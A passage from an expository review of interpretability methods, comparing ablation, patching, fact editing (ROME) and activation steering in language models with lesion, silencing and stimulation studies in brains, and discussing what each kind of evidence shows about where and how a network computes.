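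It is easier to give a narrow task to a language model than to an animal, but a model that adds two numbers still has to read the question and produce an answer in the right form, which requires many of the same components as other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much this matters in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of 1,000 examples.

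For most tasks, the circuits passed the usual test: zeroing them did more damage than zeroing an equal number of random components of the same types. But zeroing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. With one attribution method, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, much as every game needed the same 1,560 transistors. The shared components were 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

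Addition was an exception. The components that belonged only to its circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. This is good evidence that addition depends on components the other tasks mostly don't need, but it doesn't show how the models add.

Li and Subramani also built circuits out of single neurons, which were much more specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's. But the neurons changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. The coarser circuits were stable but not specific to a task, so the kind of circuit the researchers found depended largely on the unit they chose.

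### What injured brains taught

Neurologists began by studying accidental injuries. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could no longer speak but could still understand speech. Carl Wernicke described others who produced jumbled speech and couldn't understand it. Post-mortems showed that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain.

In a double dissociation, one injury impairs X and spares Y, while another impairs Y and spares X. This is stronger evidence than either injury alone. If patients with one kind of damage lose X but keep Y, X may just be harder, and so more likely to suffer from any damage. Finding other patients who lose Y but keep X rules this out.

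A double dissociation shows that two behaviours depend on partly different components. It doesn't show what those components do, or that each is dedicated to one behaviour. If removing one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stopped only *Space Invaders*, that would be a double dissociation, even though both transistors might be parts of ordinary adder circuits.

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that when he destroyed parts of rats' cortex, their loss of memory for what they had learned depended on how much he destroyed and, within wide limits, not on where. This became known as mass action. Lashley saw that the cells responsible for a habit might be spread evenly across the cortex, or that there might be no specialised cells at all. Lesions alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations. He also complained that localization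 had given "no insight" into how brain areas perform their functions or influence one another.

*Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* describes how opinion swung between theories of this kind and theories that gave each function its own place. It attributes the swings partly to new techniques and partly to what psychologists already believed about the mind. Evidence now supports each view for some functions. For example, language depends heavily on particular areas, while damage affects some other abilities more gradually.

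Silencing a brain area with a drug and destroying it can also give different results. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, an area in zebra finches that sends signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Within about 20 minutes of receiving a drug that silenced Nif, adult birds were singing something like the babbling of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds sang almost normally once they resumed singing two days later.

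To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where this worked, activity in HVC immediately fell sharply. Some of the first songs, about an hour later, were badly degraded. Over the next few days, the songs and HVC's activity both returned to what they had been before. HVC was disturbed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

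HVC evidently doesn't need Nif to specify the song. In a simulation, many HVC cells needed input from Nif to reach their firing threshold, and without it the song broke down until the cells adjusted. Someone who had only silenced Nif might have concluded that it stores the song.

Experiments on rats gave similar results. Rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, could still do so after losing their motor cortex, but temporarily silencing a much smaller part of it severely disrupted the skill. In one rat, the skill failed when researchers silenced the area with a drug, but was intact ten days after they destroyed it, even though the rat hadn't practised in the meantime.

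Ablating part of a language model is more like the drug than the permanent lesion. The model's weights are frozen, so the later layers can't adjust to the loss over the following days, and every measurement shows only the immediate effect. Zero ablation makes the problem worse because it removes a component's steady output as well as its signal, much as silencing Nif deprived HVC of the input it needed to fire. Mean ablation keeps the steady output. Researchers could also retrain the damaged model briefly and test it again, but a model that recovers may have learned a new method, whereas the birds and rats recovered without practice.

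### When a spare part hides the effect

Removing an important component may have no effect if it has a backup, as in the earlier example of exact patching. The same happens if a network's output is the larger of two components, $\max(h_1, h_2)$, and both equal 1. Setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0.

In either order, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers the output by 1. Each component's Shapley value, its average effect over the two orders, is therefore $(0 + 1)/2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it discards how the components work together. The table compares the maximum with two other ways of combining the components, again with both equal to 1.

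| Output | Drop without $h_1$ | Drop without $h_2$ | Drop without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley values and the effect of removing both components are the same in all three systems. Only the single and joint removals together show whether the components are substitutes, contribute independently or work only in combination. Adding up the single effects would give 0, 1 and 2 respectively, although the total output of each system is 1.

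Some brain areas can substitute for each other when one is damaged. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the circuits that produce rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* recounts, in a comparison of permanent and temporary lesions, that permanently destroying either area impairs these movements only for a while, whereas destroying both causes lasting problems.

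Testing for substitutes soon takes a lot of computation. The smallest model that Li and Subramani studied has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, which make 27,261 pairs. The largest has 1,188, which make 705,078 pairs. Testing every pair may still not be enough, because a function may have more than one substitute.

### Self-repair in language models

In the maximum example, $h_2$ does the same thing whether or not $h_1$ is present, but in language models the remaining components often change what they do. Researchers saw this in GPT-2 while studying how it completes sentences with one of two names. When they removed the heads that supplied the right name, other heads contributed more towards it, and heads that had been suppressing it suppressed it less.

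In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found such compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The name suggests that the model responds to an injury. A simple way to measure the response, which *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) takes from a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, is

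$\text{change in output} \approx -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}$

The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the score of the right answer. If a head adds 10 but removing it lowers the score by only 7, the self-repair is 3.

Rushing and Nanda identified at least two sources of self-repair. One is the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, what remains has a larger effect on the output. Another is a small number of neurons in late layers that partly cancel the head's output, and cancel less when the head is removed. They found self-repair noisy and thought it unlikely to have a single explanation.

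Ahmad and colleagues argue that, at least in the cases they tested, the compensating parts oppose the main component all the time rather than responding to damage. Suppose one component adds 10 to the right answer and a later one always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds. The normal total is 7. Without the first component, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the total is 0. The score therefore falls by 7 instead of 10, and the formula gives a self-repair of 3, even though no repair process has switched on.

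A single ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the main signal fails from a component that always subtracts a fixed share. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the ablation in steps. As the ablation gets stronger, the response of a backup should stay flat at first and then rise, while that of a component subtracting a fixed share should follow a straight line.

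In one study, researchers asked four language models from different companies whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted these neurons by different amounts and measured 81 neurons and other directions later in the models. The contributions of 68 varied reliably with the size of the adjustment; 52 of these counteracted the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Straight lines fitted to the results at three adjustment sizes predicted the results at sizes in between fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked.

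The ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about these models in general, because the team had selected directions that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". They also studied only one task and measured the answer at a single word. But they found the same pattern in GPT-2's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven worked against the signal. These results are good evidence that much of the apparent repair was there before the damage, but they don't rule out emergency backups.

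*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both standing opposition and backup in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The study removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another. Some later heads normally suppress the retrieved word. Their suppression shrank steadily and had almost disappeared by the tenth removal, which fits the account of a standing opposition. Meanwhile, the net contribution of a group of backup heads grew.

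Further training can also change how much self-repair a model does. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, the self-repair for one attention head grew roughly in proportion to how long the model was fine-tuned on the name task, until it shifted abruptly. So an ablation result from before fine-tuning may be a poor guide to the same head's importance afterwards.

Because of self-repair, researchers need to specify what an ablation is meant to measure. In the example with the opposing component, 7 is how much worse the model gets without the first component, not how much that component adds. Neither number is enough to establish the rule that the later component subtracts 30%, which took several doses to find.

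### Removing parts separately and together

Researchers can design better experiments by starting with several possible organisations and choosing removals that would affect them differently. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) did this in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, which reports the mouse experiments mentioned earlier. Activity that predicted a planned movement recovered after they silenced one half of a motor area, but not after they silenced both. Hu and colleagues describe three ways the two halves could work: each half might maintain its own activity, each might need the other, or each might hold a copy that can restore the other's. A third area might also hold the plan and supply both halves. The table shows the expected result in each case.

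| Organisation | One half silenced briefly | Both halves silenced briefly | Connection between them cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half works alone | That half loses the plan | Both lose it | Both can keep it |
| Each half needs the other | Both lose it | Both lose it | Neither can keep it |
| Either half can restore the other | The silenced half recovers | Both lose it | Both can keep it |
| A third area supplies both | The silenced half recovers | Both recover | Both can keep it |

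The recovery after one-sided silencing rules out the first two organisations in their simple forms. The lack of recovery after two-sided silencing rules out the third area, so the information that restored the silenced half must have come from the other half. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and found that each half could maintain the activity by itself. Only the third row fits all three results.

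None of these experiments would have been enough alone. Silencing both halves, for instance, has the same expected result in three of the four rows. It also mattered that Li and colleagues recorded the activity in each half instead of just checking whether the mouse moved correctly. If the intact half had guided the movement, the mouse's behaviour alone might not have shown whether the silenced half had recovered.

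Researchers can make much finer cuts in a language model, blocking what one component sends to another while leaving everything else it sends intact. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* used this method to study the backup heads in Pythia. Removing the retrieval heads completely made the backup heads contribute more on average. When the study blocked only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. Losing that direct input was therefore not enough to produce the backup response, which must depend on some other route through the network. The heads that suppress the retrieved word did respond when the direct path was blocked, so they seem to depend directly on the retrieval heads.

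## Patching, steering and editing: when changing a location works

Removing a component can break a behaviour for many uninteresting reasons, but turning one specific answer into another by accident is much harder. Suppose researchers change a few weights in a language model, and its answers then put Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, however they word the question. It seems natural to conclude that they have found where the model stores that fact. This is the strongest argument for localization, and researchers have often used successful edits to confirm that they had found the right place.

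### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known example comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To locate facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they used a method called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save every activation.
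2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$

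Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP blocks had a much larger effect (up to 6.6 points) than attention (1.6).

Restoring an activation might recover the answer only because it identifies the building for later layers. Restoring the original vectors for "The Space Needle" would recover the answer completely, and those vectors needn't contain anything about Seattle. Another experiment in the paper makes this explanation less likely for the middle layers. Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring the earliest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring later ones kept most of its effect. Holding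 attention fixed made no such difference. The middle MLP blocks therefore seem to do something the model needs to get from the subject to the answer.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks work like a lookup table. A pattern of activity that identifies the subject is the key, and the block's last weight matrix, $W$, turns the key $k$ into a value, $Wk$, that contains facts about the subject. They tested the idea by writing new entries into the table, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

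1. It computes $k$ by averaging the block's inner activations at the end of the subject over about 50 short contexts.
2. It searches for an output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. It replaces $W$ with

$\hat{W} = W + \dfrac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ makes the fraction collapse to $v - Wk$, so the block now outputs exactly $v$ for the Space Needle. The formula keeps the change for other keys as small as possible.

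ROME's edits worked well. In a test of 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one practically every time, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also installed the new facts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan's field stayed the same.

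The edits also generalised best at the middle layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". But they conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a block can store the new fact but doesn't show that the block stored the old one.

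### Does the trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing, averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores each fact, it should also predict which edits succeed for that fact. For example, editing layer 6 should work better for a fact traced to layer 6 than for one traced to layer 18.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that researchers usually edited. For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and ran a separate ROME edit at each of the nine. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

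$\text{rewrite score} = \dfrac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful where tracing suggested that the layer held more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

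These numbers call for caution because ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The last layer probably accounts for much of the large share of variance explained by the choice of layer. But the conclusion also holds on harder measures. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 points. The results were similar for a second model, a second dataset, other editing methods, and a version of tracing that sets activations to zero. They also held for the 74 facts that tracing had placed in only a few layers.

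Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, since a new entry needn't go where the old one was, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. For ROME, tracing added almost nothing even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location should help most. Tracing helped predict success only for fact forcing, which trains the model to give the true answer even when the subject is noisy, nearly the same situation as in tracing itself. When fact forcing was done by fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3 percentage points of variance beyond the choice of layer. Despite this relationship, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

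Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 16 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without changing the information in layer 16. This explanation can't be complete, since later layers also depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. But it would explain how the tracing results and the edits could both be sound, because an edit could alter the answer from a layer other than the one where tracing finds activations that carry information about the fact.

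### Optimised edits at random places

ROME's second step searches for an output that produces the desired answer. A thorough enough search might succeed almost anywhere, in which case success would be weak evidence about the location. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this possibility for the concept of truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

Wang and Veitch began with an earlier result on a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. A method called inference-time intervention trains a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs. The model then gives more truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When Wang and Veitch applied the method to 16 randomly chosen heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable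 effect. They tested 16 such random sets, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the direction. A head where the probe performs poorly will usually also get a noisy direction, so the random heads may have received worse edits. To compare locations fairly, Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, using a training method that makes truthful answers more probable and false ones less so. The optimised edits worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as fine-tuning across the whole model, and they often worked just as well at random heads.

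Sixteen heads might give the search too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, intervening on that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, yet none of the five had an accurate probe. If someone had studied only one of these five heads, the evidence that it "contains" truthfulness would have looked almost perfect.

Each edit wrote its change through one head, but the size of the change could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer, so the edits were slightly less local than "a single head" suggests. The experiment also covers only one model and one behaviour. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of prepared answers instead of the text the model wrote. They consider it possible, but not established, that these heads have something to do with what the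 model "knows". Still, a single counterexample is enough to refute the general inference from "an edit here works" to "the behaviour is located here".

### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Patching a whole component seems less open to this objection because it copies a value that the network itself computed. But patching along a single direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong.

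For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. The output is therefore $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$. The network copies its input through unit 3. Unit 1 also contains $x$, but its output weight is zero, so it can't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

To patch from activation $h_A$ into activation $h_B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers compute

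$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$

Now take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two units that don't carry the answer, and patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Their strengths along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding that to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives the patched values $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

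| What is patched from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch along $v$ works perfectly, as does the patch to unit 3. Unit 1 carries the information that the input has changed, and the patch transfers it to unit 2, which is normally inactive but strongly connected to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

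Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-2 completed a sentence with one of two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name came first, and later heads use it to pick the right one. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this block and another in the residual stream just after it, so that patching along either would switch the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

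| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that, like unit 1 in the small network, can't influence the output by itself. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. After replacing the block's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction that worked there. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, so the model appears to use that direction.

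This also helps to explain the editing results of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues showed mathematically that a ROME edit does much the same thing as patching along one direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such patches closely imitated ROME's edits, and they stopped working once the disconnected part was removed. An edit of this kind can therefore succeed whether or not the layer stores the fact. That is fine for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but the edit's success does not show that the fact was stored there.

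Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and testing whether the patch still works. They also recommend checking which part of the direction differs between the prompts, and comparing the patch's result with that of patching the whole component. They advise patching in the residual stream where possible, because all the information at a given token has to pass through it, and finding out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

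Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the arithmetic but object to the word "illusion". They point out that even unit 3, which does carry the answer, fails the first check. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, which is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The first part can't affect the output, because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

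The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the genuine one does worse. Rescaling both remainders to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 for both. Either way, the check can't distinguish them in this network, because it has a single output. Only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, affects that output, and removing the disconnected part turns every other direction into that one. The check should be more informative in GPT-2's MLP block, where 768 of the 3,072 dimensions can affect the output.

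Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch to the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A patch can halve the model's preference for the right name and still have little effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the wrong one 49.5%, shifting these to 50.25% and 49.75% halves the preference. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this size would together change the answer.

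The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. If the MLP block contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them, Wu and colleagues would count this as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues find such cancellation implausible, since it would have to occur in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. They concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where a different choice of axes makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. But if the question is how GPT-2 chooses a name on ordinary prompts, the whole-block patch is hard to dismiss, because the model gets the right name just as well when given the block's entire normal output from the other prompt.

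### What a successful steer shows

Steering doesn't copy anything from another run. In the most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as flattering the user or not. They average the differences between the activations at one layer and add a multiple of the result while the model runs:

$v = \dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$

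If steering along a direction makes the model more flattering, the direction affects flattery. But an average gain can hide failures. If steering raises a score by 3 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 30, the average is still a gain of 1.5 points. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that the effect of steering varied between inputs, sometimes because of irrelevant biases, and that some directions stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

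Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built steering directions from seven kinds of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). All seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. The directions often differed, yet none was clearly better than the others. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training pairs pointed the same way and the two groups of activations were well separated. Braun concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

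*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that good separation predicts successful steering, but leaves open whether the model uses that separation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that substantially different directions could produce the same behaviour. Successful steering along a direction therefore can't show that this direction is the one that represents the trait.

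Sometimes a direction doesn't control what its name suggests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models on questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When they built the directions, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Steering towards "expected" raised the score for C. They then kept the directions fixed and changed what the letters meant.

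With A now standing for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still pushed the model towards the old letters. The gap between the old target letter and its rival grew by 3.00 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4.63 under the original labels, while the gap between the intended meaning and its rival shrank by 0.33. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z, the effect moved to the corresponding letter, wherever it appeared in the list. One part of the direction, to which the model's choice between letters is especially sensitive, had 15.4% of the direction's squared length but retained 96.3% of this effect.

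The original test would have looked like a clear success for a "social norms direction". Results on other tasks were mixed. On one dataset of moral judgements, steering mostly followed the meaning. On a test of logical relations between sentences, it followed the letters overall but not in every model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the effect of steering depends mainly on how the direction changes word scores when it is passed straight to the model's output layer. This gives a reason to expect such cases, because a direction can work by promoting certain words without going through the reasoning that would normally lead to them.

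*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and willingness to accept correction. It built its directions on one set of examples, chose the layer and strength on others, and tested the fixed result on new ones. The gains carried over very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The directions also did much better than random directions of the same length and directions built with shuffled labels. This is good evidence that the particular direction mattered, and that steering did not help merely by disturbing the models.

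Raj also tested whether steering damaged the model's general abilities. A steer passed if it still shifted the behaviour on new examples and lowered the model's score on each of three general tests by no more than a set limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen steers passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Even those that passed could harm abilities that the three tests didn't cover, and their effects didn't always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free writing.

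A prompt can also control a model very well, even when its author doesn't know where the model represents the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two small models write about a given concept, and asking in the prompt beat every method that changed the activations. Sparse autoencoders did badly in that comparison, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

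### Stimulating face-selective cortex

Brain researchers can run an experiment much like steering when a patient with epilepsy has electrodes in place for medical reasons. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues studied a patient with electrodes over part of the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Scans and recordings had shown that two sites there responded selectively to faces. When the researchers passed a current between the two sites, the patient reported that the faces of people in the room had "metamorphosed".

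This result is valuable largely because of its comparisons. Pretending to stimulate had no effect on how faces looked, and neither did stimulating a nearby pair of electrodes that weren't selective for faces. Objects looked the same during real stimulation. The area therefore affects how faces look, and the effect isn't due to suggestion, to current in any part of the region, or to a general disturbance of vision. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported an even more specific effect in another patient, who saw illusory faces on top of ordinary objects while the objects didn't change.

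Yet neither experiment shows how the brain recognises a face. Parvizi's patient could still name famous people in pictures without significant difficulty during stimulation. The current also forces many cells to fire together in a way that a real face wouldn't, much as steering adds the same direction to every activation. When Sebastian Moeller and colleagues stimulated one face-selective patch in monkeys in 2008, several others also became active, so the stimulated site may be only one part of the system that produces the effect.

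### Choosing the right comparison

A successful edit supports the claim that researchers can control a particular behaviour by changing a particular location in a particular way, on inputs like those they tested. Any stronger claim depends on what they compare the edit with.

Researchers who claim that a location is special have to edit other locations too, and search just as hard for a good edit in each. They can then calculate a p-value with the formula that Méloux and colleagues use for random networks. Suppose an optimised edit to one head makes a model as truthful as full fine-tuning does. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, five of 24 random heads did equally well, which gives a p-value of $(1 + 5)/(24 + 1) = 0.24$. A head picked at random would therefore do as well about one time in four. Parvizi's nearby electrodes served the same purpose as these random heads.

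To test whether a direction means what its label suggests, researchers need to compare it with random directions of the same length and with directions built from shuffled labels, as in Raj's study. Comparisons with other locations do not answer this question. Researchers also need to change the wording, or the letters that stand for the answers, because a direction that only represents "answer C" would still easily outperform a random one. Testing other abilities then shows whether the edit changes one behaviour or many. An edit that makes a model more truthful and worse at arithmetic may still be useful, but calling its location "the truthfulness heads" would be misleading.

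A claim about how the network ordinarily works needs different evidence, because all these edits might work through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Patching the whole component with values from ordinary runs is a good start, as it was for GPT-2's MLP block. The evidence is stronger if researchers say in advance what the component computes and predict how each change should alter the answer.

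## What must be added to a location to know the mechanism

Researchers can predict how a change inside a network should alter its answer only if they have an algorithm in mind. The best-known case where they found one comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Its task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way with 12, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

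### Addition by rotation

The network represents numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. Their sum is 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the angle for 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$

$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$

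The cosine and sine for 8 are −0.5 and −0.87, and for 7 they are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\dfrac{2\pi(15 - c)}{12}\right)$

The score is 1 for $c = 3$, 0.87 for its neighbours 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, which is opposite 3 on the clock.

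With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The trained network avoids this near-tie by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Different wrong answers come close on each circle, so when the network adds up the five scores, the right answer has a clearly higher total.

Nanda and colleagues had evidence for each step. In the weights, the vectors for the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that turns the MLP block's activity into output scores was almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Each wave has a matching direction in the MLP block's activations, and the activations along that direction followed the cosine or sine of the *sum* of the inputs, which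 accounted for at least 93% of the variance in each case.

Ablation supported this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of the inputs. The network's already tiny error rose by 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. An ordinary ablation, such as replacing a neuron with its average, can be done without knowing what the neuron does. This test is more demanding because it requires a formula for the neuron's output.

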